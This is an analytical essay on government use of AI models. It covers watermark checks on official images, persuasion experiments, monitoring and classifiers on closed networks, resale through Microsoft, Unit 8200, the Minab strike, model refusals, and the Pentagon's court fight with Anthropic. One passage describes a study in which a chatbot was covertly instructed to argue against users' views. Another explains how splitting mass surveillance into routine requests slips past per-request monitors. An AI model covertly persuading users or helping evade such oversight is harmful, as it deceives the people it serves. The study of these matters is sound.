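These marks have already revealed the use of AI in official images. In June 2026 the White House posted a picture of a golden eagle attached to one of its balconies. The file's metadata showed that the picture was AI-generated, according to *Metadata reveals Trump post about 'golden gift' to US* (Henderson, 2026). In October Trump posted a photograph of a supposedly restored White House column. Google's detector labelled it "made or edited with OpenAI", as gen-ai.news (2026) reported in *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work*. Reddit users had also noticed that the steps on either side of the column didn't match.

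Officials can benefit from watermarks too. Novak (2026), in *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, investigated viral pictures that appeared to show Trump kissing a woman on a golf course. ZeroGPT, a popular detector, rated one of them "93% real", but a SynthID check found OpenAI's watermark.

The altered arrest photograph shows how such checks can fail. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes asking Gemini three times whether the picture contained the SynthID watermark. The first answer was that Google's AI had altered the picture, the second that it was authentic, and the third that Google's AI had not made it. The second answer didn't mention SynthID, so Gemini may never have run the check. Google could not reproduce the first result, and outsiders had no other easy way to read the watermark. Google has since opened a public checking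 website, which should at least let people check images without relying on a chatbot's answers.

Finding an AI tool's mark in a picture doesn't show how much somebody changed, and the absence of a mark proves little because the picture may come from a tool that doesn't add one. Developers could partly address this by requiring agencies to keep the original file and its editing record for several years, so that a defendant's lawyer could request them.

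### What the persuasion experiments imply

An agency can also use a model to argue with people. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

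In the first experiment, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth, AI competed with professional fundraisers to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised average donations by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

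The AI apparently won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

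Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a custom-built chatbot, which behaved normally for the first four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

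The researchers asked people whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument moved support by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Covert argument did have a detectable effect on a more sensitive three-question scale, but it was about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

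Conversations with the covert chatbot seldom gave it an opening to argue. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it mention basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. Users also found it slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, kept it restrained and didn't train it to persuade, so a determined government might be more persuasive.

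Hackenburg's results suggest that developers need rules for open persuasion as well as secret propaganda. If a ministry runs a chatbot that defends its pension reform, the chatbot should identify the ministry, and staff should regularly check its claims, since users probably won't notice false ones. The developer could also limit the length of replies. Shorter replies would weaken the chatbot's advantage over human opponents, but people in the experiment also felt they learned less from them.

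The covert study suggests that secretly slanting a general-purpose assistant is a poor way to change minds, mainly because people rarely discuss policy with it. But a government can create more opportunities to persuade people than a chatbot company can, because people have to use government services. Someone who asks a benefits chatbot why her payment is late can't ask a competitor instead, and the ministry could use the conversation to defend its welfare cuts. A developer should ban policy advocacy in chatbots that provide public services.

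Covert persuasion should be banned even when it barely works, because it deceives the people it targets. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect it by checking whether a chatbot's answers to the same prompts become more politicised. Neither study tested images, government messages or crowds of fake supporters, so the small effect of covert persuasion is no reason to think those are harmless.

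### Whether officials should get the same rule

Developers should ban every government agency from hiding its sponsorship of public messages, since voters can't judge a government by messages they don't know are official. Anthropic already forbids users to conceal who is behind messages meant to influence public opinion. Undercover police work justifies a narrow exception for investigations, but not for public messages.

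Developers should apply the same basic rules to everyone and add special terms only where the state has unusual power over people, as it does over prisoners and benefit claimants. A long list of special bans would make it easier for a government to accuse the developer of political bias. There is still a case for stricter rules for governments, because people may trust a photograph more if it comes from an official account, and a person defamed by a federal press officer may have nobody to sue.

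### Five requests

A developer should allow a vaccination poster that carries the health department's name. The poster is meant to persuade, but readers can see who is behind it. If it shows a photorealistic image of an invented family, the image should be labeled so that nobody mistakes them for real patients. A drawing of a family needs no label. The department should not invent a doctor who recommends the vaccine, because readers would trust an endorsement that no doctor gave. Staff also need to check the medical claims.

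An obvious cartoon of a political opponent should usually be acceptable too, because nobody will mistake it for a photograph. Huamani contrasted the White House's earlier cartoonlike images with the realistic arrest picture, and developers should make the same distinction. Current policies don't clearly allow such cartoons. Anthropic exempts clearly disclosed satire from its impersonation ban, but not from its ban on humiliating people. OpenAI bans political campaigning, which might cover a cartoon released during an election.

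Legislators, not the developer, should decide whether taxpayers fund such cartoons. But the developer should refuse if the target is a private person, such as a detained migrant, because a detainee usually can't answer mockery from a ministry as a party leader can.

The developer should have its model refuse to make a realistic altered arrest photograph, even with a label. The person in it can't freely consent, the picture could influence her jurors, and people can crop out the label. Police have no legitimate need to change a prisoner's expression, but they may need to blur a bystander's face or brighten a dark image, and the model should help with those edits.

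It should also refuse to create a network of fake citizens praising a policy. A label wouldn't help, because the posts only work if readers believe that real people wrote them. Even if every factual claim were true, the posts would still mislead readers about how many people support the policy. Anthropic bans this practice by name. It is hard to detect because a request for one post by a retired nurse who likes the new bus lanes looks harmless, so a developer has to look for an account that requests hundreds of such posts in different voices. An agency that wants to show public support can quote real supporters who agree to it.

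AI developers should allow police to create decoy profiles for child-abuse investigations under a written exception. Anthropic's public policy bans content "designed to impersonate a minor" and makes no exception for police, so a police force would need special contract terms. OpenAI would have to approve the work and probably waive its ban on deceit. The exception should require an invented face, forbid any sexualised image, and name the investigation and the supervisor responsible. The police should keep a record of every image for the court.

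A suspect in one of these investigations could upload the decoy's picture to a public watermark checker and discover that AI made it. To prevent this, the developer could supply images without the usual marks, or with a watermark that only it can read. The second option is safer because the developer could still trace an image that turned up outside the investigation.

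## Enforcing the rules on a customer that works in secret

A watermark that only the developer can read might expose a misused image after it leaves the agency, but most of an agency's work with a model stays inside. If officials use a model to profile protesters, the developer will find out only if its monitoring catches the requests, the agency admits to them, an auditor finds them or somebody talks to a journalist.

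Classified work makes all of these less likely. OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak points out in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that the public might never have heard of the National Security Agency's overreach if Edward Snowden, a contractor, had not leaked its files in 2013.

### What the safeguards miss

The refusals a model learned in training still work inside a closed network, without anyone from the developer watching. But the developer gets no alert when the model refuses a request there, so it won't know that anyone made the request. The customer may also want a version that refuses less, such as the OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" that the Pentagon sought. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards".

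The public version of ChatGPT refuses to rank targets for drone strikes. A developer could remove that refusal for an air force but keep the model's refusal to profile citizens. Outsiders can't tell which refusals a developer has removed from a government version unless it publishes test results for that version.

Classifiers are separate programs that score requests and answers, then block or flag the suspicious ones. Someone has to review the flags, and on a closed network the reviewers may be the agency's own staff, who could be the people breaking the rules.

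Cloud-only deployment partly solves the enforcement problem, because the developer runs the classifiers and can update them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* reports that OpenAI contrasts this arrangement with other developers' reliance on usage policies. But a developer may be unable to read what is on the servers it operates, because only cleared employees may see classified prompts, and a contract can forbid even them to look. The developer also cannot track a list of names after an official copies it into another system.

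Cleared engineers who work beside the customer can see how people really use a model, which no classifier can. But their main job is to make the system useful to the officials they would have to report, and they can't describe classified work to uncleared colleagues, who may include the executives responsible for suspending the service. The government can also withdraw their clearances, and since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) American courts have rarely second-guessed such decisions. A developer should assign at least one cleared employee solely to compliance and make sure that a cleared executive can act on what that employee finds.

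Logs record who asked for what and what the model produced. In a closed network the agency usually keeps the logs, so it could delete embarrassing entries or never record them. Audits are similarly weak if the agency chooses which entries the auditor sees. The auditor should pick entries at random, from storage that shows when anybody has removed something.

OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* concedes that the company's visibility in highly sensitive settings "may appropriately be limited". It promises layered safeguards, with audit logs and misuse classifiers where the risk warrants them. It also says OpenAI should not deploy powerful systems where "no appropriate actor" can meaningfully oversee their use. This test is demanding if OpenAI applies it honestly, because it would rule out a deployment that neither the company nor any independent official could inspect.

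### Surveillance made of ordinary requests

Suppose 400 officials each ask a model to summarise the public posts of 50 people a day. Each request looks like a routine background check, which many agencies have good reasons to run. Over 250 working days, the officials would cover five million people. A classifier that examines one request at a time would not flag any of them, because no single request is mass surveillance.

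Barak hopes that imperfect safeguards will still catch something among so many requests. That hope is justified if abusive requests look at least slightly different from legitimate ones. If a classifier has only a 1% chance of catching each abusive request, independently of the others, it will almost certainly catch at least one of 10,000.

A classifier doesn't help reviewers find abusive requests that look the same as legitimate ones. If 10,000 abusive requests arrive among a million legitimate background checks, and the classifier flags 1% of both, reviewers receive 100 flags for abusive requests and 10,000 for legitimate ones. About one flag in 101 concerns abuse, the same share as in the traffic as a whole, so a flagged request is no more likely to be abusive than one picked at random. Reviewers wouldn't recognise the 100 abusive requests when they read them either.

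The evidence of misuse is in the pattern of an office's searches. A monitoring system could count how many people the office has looked up and how many of them have a case number, and check whether an unusual share attended the same march. High counts alone prove little, since a tax office properly deals with millions of people. The developer has to compare the counts with what the agency said it would do.

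Counting also requires records of the requests that look harmless. Amazon's cloud service keeps only flagged traffic for most OpenAI models, so nobody could later reconstruct a pattern of requests from those records. Keeping everything would create a new file on the people officials looked up. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping running totals and case numbers longer than the text of the requests.

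Even then, one supplier may see only a fraction of the work. The Pentagon has seven suppliers for its classified networks, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026). If an agency divides its work among several of them, even for ordinary reasons, only someone with access to the agency's records can add up the total.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model, suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best policy for all of them. Anthropic says this can also help when users split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. It probably does help when the task is a dangerous recipe. But most of 1,000 strangers who want somebody's posts summarised are probably recruiters, journalists or curious acquaintances, so the sensible policy is to help.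 The exercise gives the model no way to detect that all 1,000 requests came from one ministry.

### The Pentagon's access through Microsoft

A developer's rules may not apply to a customer that buys its models through another company. OpenAI's usage policy banned military use of its models until January 2024. Microsoft, which was licensed to sell OpenAI's technology, began offering GPT-4 to defence customers in June 2023, according to The Intercept (2024).

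Unnamed sources told Wired that the Pentagon experimented with OpenAI's models that year through Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Gizmodo. Microsoft confirmed that the service became available to the US government in 2023 and was subject to Microsoft's own terms. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* also says that access through Azure was not subject to the same policies as OpenAI's own service.

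OpenAI's ban didn't bind the people using the model, so anyone who read its policy in 2023 would reasonably but wrongly have concluded that armies couldn't use GPT-4. Nobody seems to have hidden anything from OpenAI here, and nothing published shows that Microsoft broke its agreement with the company.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, described "layers of opacity caused by technical design and policy" that make it harder for the public to understand military AI. Resale adds one of these layers. The reseller holds the account records, the developer knows how the model behaves, and the agency knows the purpose, so none of them can easily recognise a breach alone. A developer should at least require the reseller to report how many government customers it has, which rules apply to them, and how often it has investigated any of them. If the reseller's terms are looser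 than the developer's, the developer should disclose this in its public policy.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The best-documented case of a technology company withdrawing services from a state customer over surveillance involves Microsoft. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Most of the people under surveillance were not Israeli citizens, but Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians anywhere.

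The unit had reportedly used Azure for this since 2022, because its own computers couldn't hold a whole population's calls. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, according to *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025). Microsoft had reviewed its Israeli work earlier that year and announced in May that, based on what it knew then, it had kept its human rights commitments.

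The newspaper report prompted another review. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees on 25 September that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain storage and AI services. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company examined its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, which included information on the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and AI services, and never looked at the customer's content. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

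Microsoft could confirm a good deal without examining the content of any call. Much of that evidence must have been in its files already, but the earlier review had raised no alarm. A supplier that won't read its customers' data can still notice that a military unit is storing far more than its stated purpose requires, and ask why. For a language model, the equivalent signs would be the number of requests, the amount of text processed and the hours at which automated jobs run.

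The withdrawal came about seven weeks after publication, but the unit had apparently moved the data out of the Netherlands within days. Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to the Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon did not comment. Israeli military officials said they had backed everything up and lost no operational capability. They had an obvious motive to play down the damage, but the quick move makes their account plausible.

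The suspension therefore ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance, but probably did much less to stop the surveillance itself. It also delayed the unit and warned other customers that Microsoft would enforce its terms. Rights groups wanted more, and in October Human Rights Watch (2025) published a letter that Access Now and others had sent to Microsoft privately.

Berger worries about the power this gives a company. If suppliers often cut off security agencies that keep sensitive data with them, agencies may stop using private suppliers, especially foreign ones. He also asks whether a company that objects to such a programme should worry about the agency's use of Word and Excel. The company could reasonably suspend the services that make surveillance possible on that scale, such as bulk storage or automated transcription, and keep providing office software. While it investigates, it could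 also block new processing and preserve its own records, without destroying data that the agency may need for legitimate purposes.

Suspension is also harder to enforce when the customer depends on the model. Hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, the US military reportedly used it in strikes on Iran. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, wrote that Claude was so deeply built into the Pentagon's systems that removing it would take months. If the president's order couldn't get the model switched off quickly, a notice of breach from Anthropic would have been very unlikely to.

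### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of those strikes, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the missile was probably an American Tomahawk. US Central Command was using Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that draws on Claude and other AI tools to propose and rank targets.

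In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used*, 2026). He still thought the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because "a human makes the final decision".

The Next Web found the two statements hard to reconcile, since somebody who doesn't know how a model was used can't know whether its users obeyed a rule. Amodei might have meant that Maven's design always requires a person to approve a strike, which he could know without knowing about this one. But that would establish only that somebody approved the strike, not that they had time to think. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many teams may have worked at once, and officers may have checked some targets long before, so the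 average doesn't prove that anybody rushed. But it does show that Anthropic would need to know how long the reviewers took and how often they rejected a proposal, and Anthropic knows neither.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, has warned that putting Claude into the system could dilute human judgement. Nobody has shown that Claude contributed to the Minab strike. The case matters for domestic surveillance because the developer would be just as far from the user if a police force bought the same kind of platform. A developer that can't check whether customers follow a rule should say that it doesn't know.

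### Whether the model itself should refuse

If the developer can't see into a closed network, the model is the only one of its safeguards certain to be present when an official types an unlawful order. This might matter because, as Barak explains, authoritarian governments have always needed large, obedient bureaucracies, and some of the people in them leak, complain or disobey. An AI workforce loyal to whoever writes its instructions would do none of these things.

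Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. *Claude's Constitution* compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review. For less extreme requests, the model has to weigh a long list of values that Anthropic has deliberately left unranked. They include privacy and "freedom from undue surveillance", but also the rule of law and "legitimate authority". These values conflict when a police force asks the model to identify a suspect's associates.

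It isn't clear which government models this applies to. Anthropic says in the current version of *Claude's Constitution* that it wrote the document for its general-access models and that it has some specialised models that "don't fully fit" it. The law review article concludes that the constitution does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the Pentagon. Anthropic's wording doesn't establish that, since a model could depart from the document on weapons and still follow it on political persecution. The company could settle this by publishing which parts it changes for governments.

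OpenAI's equivalent, its *Model Spec* (2025), commits the company "across all deployments" to the principle that its models should never facilitate persecution or mass surveillance. For the August 2026 update, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes concerning teenagers, false premises and other matters, but do not mention these red lines.

The Model Spec's commitment is broader than OpenAI's later principles for government partners, because it isn't limited to domestic surveillance. A programme that analysed a foreign population's messages would seem to violate the Model Spec but not the partnership principles. OpenAI should explain which takes precedence.

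But the red lines appear in the overview, which OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers, not in the direct instructions to the model. Those instructions set up a chain of command. "Root" rules, which no customer can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's own messages, then those of the business using the model, and then the user's. Root rules mostly forbid actions such as contributing to catastrophes, causing direct physical harm or breaking the law. Within those limits, the model should generally follow the instructions it is given.

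OpenAI defended this approach in March 2026, arguing that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society. The approach makes the model more predictable. OpenAI uses the overview to settle ambiguous cases, but a lawful, politely worded request to profile critics may not look ambiguous.

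The main objection to relying on a model to refuse abusive orders is that it has so little information. Barak imagines a tax agency run by AI, whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each audit might be justified on paper, and nothing the model had access to would show that somebody chose the taxpayer for her politics. A human auditor who reads the news may notice that all of this month's cases are opposition donors. Anthropic admits that Claude typically can't verify who is asking or why. It adds that a person who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility, which is fair but doesn't protect the taxpayer from the audit.

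Models also have no legal authority. An article in Lawfare asks where a company gets the power to confer constitutional authority on its product. An official who refuses an order can defend her refusal before a tribunal, which may rule against her, whereas a model's refusal is final unless somebody retrains the model or finds another. Khlaaf told The Intercept that she was worried to see companies deciding matters of warfare that are "ultimately state obligations", including the safeguards on a state's military use of models. Copies of a model will also tend to make the same mistake about a doubtful order, whereas officials will disagree with one another.

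These objections are strong when whether a request is wrong depends on facts outside the conversation, but weak when the request itself shows that it is wrong. No context could justify inventing a witness statement, or searching for grounds to audit people because they donated to the opposition, so a model should refuse such requests whoever makes them. When a request is merely suspicious, the model could pause the task, ask for the legal basis and send the question to a named supervisor, so that a person takes responsibility and leaves a record.

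OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and Anthropic says much the same about Claude. Developers should therefore test these refusals in the versions that governments receive, including on legitimate requests that sound alarming.

### Inspectors, courts and legislatures

Public bodies can demand records that a supplier may never see. Inspectors general work inside American agencies, investigate waste and abuse, and often have access to classified files. One exposed Homeland Security's improper purchases of phone location data. But the president can remove inspectors general. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law requiring notice to Congress, but did not reinstate those who sued.

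Courts can stop a programme altogether, if somebody can bring a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was intercepting, or was about to intercept, their messages. They lacked that evidence because the programme was secret. Berger adds that courts in many democracies, including Israel's, tend to defer to the government on national security.

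The United Kingdom makes complaints somewhat easier. Its Investigatory Powers Tribunal can examine secret evidence and hear people who have no proof that anyone watched them. A separate commissioner inspects how the agencies use their powers.

Legislatures can use their control of money to press departments for information. After months without answers about Minab, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would limit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he released the investigation, according to Amnesty International USA. The limit would bind him only if the provision became law. Committees also need staff who know what to ask for, because a request for "all records about AI" could produce millions of pages.

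In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised democratic oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and product credits over the following year. It also plans to test tools that let authorised reviewers examine the inputs and outputs of an AI-assisted decision and see which other software the model used. The oversight bodies would keep control of the evidence and the findings. OpenAI says that it does not oversee the government, "nor should it".

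The tools could be very useful to a reviewer with complete records, who could check how many people an office looked up and why, which a supplier can't do. The sum is small, though, at 2.5% of the maximum value of OpenAI's original Pentagon agreement, and part of it is credit for OpenAI's own services. Reviewers would also be using one company's AI to examine decisions that the same company's AI had influenced. OpenAI says the tools will work with other developers' models "where feasible", and oversight bodies should insist that they do. They should also check a sample by hand.

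Training and credits won't help a reviewer if the agency refuses to let them in. A developer could do more by selling only to agencies that give an independent overseer access, since its own principles already require that someone suitable can oversee the system.

### What a developer can publish about exceptions

Anthropic and OpenAI both let some government customers depart from their public rules, and neither publishes a list of those exceptions. In its Model Spec, OpenAI promises people transparency about the important rules behind its models' behaviour, especially where changes affect fundamental rights, but only for products it sells directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. A citizen can therefore learn more about the rules for the chatbot she uses than about the rules for one that an agency uses on her.

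Some secrecy is necessary. Publishing the name of an undercover unit or the exact trigger for a classifier would help the wrong people. Most exceptions could still appear in a public register, with an entry like this:

> A state police force may use the model to compare faces in recorded footage with a photograph of a missing child. A supervisor must approve each search. The force must delete all other results within 30 days. The exception expires on 30 June 2027.

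A suspect learns nothing useful from this, but the public can see which rule the developer waived and what replaced it. The public could also see whether exceptions meant for missing children had begun to cover protesters. For intelligence agencies, a developer might have to combine several customers into one entry and give numbers in ranges. American technology companies already report secret national security demands this way.

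The register should include requests the developer turned down, violations it confirmed and services it suspended, again without operational details. Barak, too, thinks companies can at least be public about the process when they can't report everything. TechRadar reported that during the argument over OpenAI's Pentagon contract, his colleague Noam Brown thought people's safety shouldn't depend on trusting either AI companies or spy agencies. A register compiled by the developer alone would still require such trust, so an outside auditor with security clearance should compare it with the contracts each year and report publicly whether it is complete.

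## When a government punishes a developer for refusing

A developer that rejects a government's terms, or suspends an agency for breaking them, has to consider how the government will respond. The most detailed example is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic after the company refused the "all lawful purposes" clause in February 2026. The government used or threatened to use almost every power it had over the company, and two courts have since disagreed about how much of this was legal.

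### From buying elsewhere to compulsion

A government's mildest response to a refusal is to buy from another developer. An agency can let a contract lapse, and American government contracts usually let the agency cancel early for its own convenience. Anthropic never claimed a right to keep the Pentagon as a customer.

At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department "had many other vendors to choose from", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He also called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable". But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and from anyone affiliated with the department. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply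 Claude without the restrictions.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 makes it a crime to wilfully refuse to put a government order first. The rules let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the company doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage restrictions were terms of sale. The government could have answered that the phrase means prices and payment dates, and that Anthropic already supplied the item, since its two remaining restrictions existed only in the contract. An order to train a new model with fewer refusals would have been harder for the government to defend, because Anthropic would have had to make something it didn't sell. No court has had to decide any of this, because the government didn't carry out its threat to use the Act.

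Hegseth tried to stop Anthropic's other customers from doing business with it. On 27 February he announced on X that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a company that made army boots from using Claude to answer emails from its civilian customers. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, called the ban a "secondary boycott". The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised it, but the department never withdrew it.

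### Two statutes and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws at once. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that foreign suppliers might hide malicious code in military equipment. It applies only to the Defense Department's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command and weapons. The department may exclude a supplier from those systems, including as a subcontractor, because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. The secretary must first find in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and must explain to Congress which ones he considered.

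The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Agencies outside the Pentagon can use it too, and it covers a wider range of information technology. Its definition of risk refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". The agency must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, but can act first when national security is urgently at stake.

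Anthropic needed two cases because the 2018 law sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The 2010 law has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged the designation under that law in a trial court in San Francisco, along with Hegseth's boycott and President Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Claude.

### From the designation to the first rulings

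Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before Hegseth's deadline had passed. Hegseth's post followed a little over an hour later. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, finished a four-page risk memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. Anthropic received its notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

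The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

Lin acted first, temporarily blocking the 2010-law designation, the boycott and Trump's order on 26 March. She left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, and both sides then asked that court to wait for the decision in Washington.

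The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the 2018-law designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military purchasing during a war. Fox News reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness". But the judges had decided only whether the designation would stay in force during the case. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they described the questions as "novel and difficult" and asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

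From early April, one designation was blocked and the other was in force. The one in force stopped contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, as MeriTalk explained, but it didn't apply to their unrelated business.

Meanwhile, the government kept working with the company. In April, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and the Pentagon's own National Security Agency reportedly began deploying it.

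### Lin's ruling of 27 August

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The central claim was retaliation. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its speech, so Anthropic had to show its public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government could still defeat that claim by proving it would have done the same without the criticism.

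The government's own words made the first part fairly easy. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Trump had called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". Michael wrote in his memorandum that the company's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government replied that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. This is its strongest argument, since the designation did follow directly from that refusal. Lin rejected it for two main reasons. First, Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had praised Claude and given the company a top secret facility clearance. Second, the government now also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, a possibility that accepting the term would not have removed.

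Lin found no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its models. Michael had warned that the company could disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it couldn't access a deployed model, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before approving it. The government then cited the risk of a poisoned update instead. At a hearing on 30 July, its lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't inspect them like hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

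The lawyers had a point, because testing cannot yet rule out hidden behaviour in a large model, but the same is true of the models the Pentagon bought instead. Anthropic differed only in that the department lacked "trust" in it, which Lin attributed to the company's public criticism.

The government's behaviour also made its fear of sabotage hard to believe. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security three days before he declared it a danger. Michael, who had written the risk assessment, was still trying to close a deal after the designation, so this is hard to explain as one official sincerely fearing sabotage while another wanted the product.

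Lin found several other violations:

- The 2010 law covers covert acts by an adversary, and Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms.
- The department's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary. Michael, who held a different post, wrote it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.
- The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, such as simply ending the contract.
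- Anthropic had no chance to respond before the government called it a security risk and barred it from federal work, which violated due process.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for some agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order. She also repeated that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Thayer, who filed the only outside brief in Washington supporting the government, complained that her ruling gave too little weight to the resulting uncertainty for military operations.

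### The D.C. Circuit's decision of 25 September

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The fullest account of their reasoning is *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

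Anthropic argued that the law was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. Katsas read its words more literally. To "manipulate" a product can mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" a use can mean to decline to allow it. Neither requires a bad motive, so the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

On that reading, the facts favoured the Pentagon. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for. The parties had also argued about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk, and held that the president and the secretary must decide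 how to balance such risks.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI. It held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded from the law's wording and history that Congress meant to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. Under the majority's definition, she wrote, a contractor is certain to count as a manipulator once it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. All three judges were appointed by Republican presidents, so the panel did not split along party lines.

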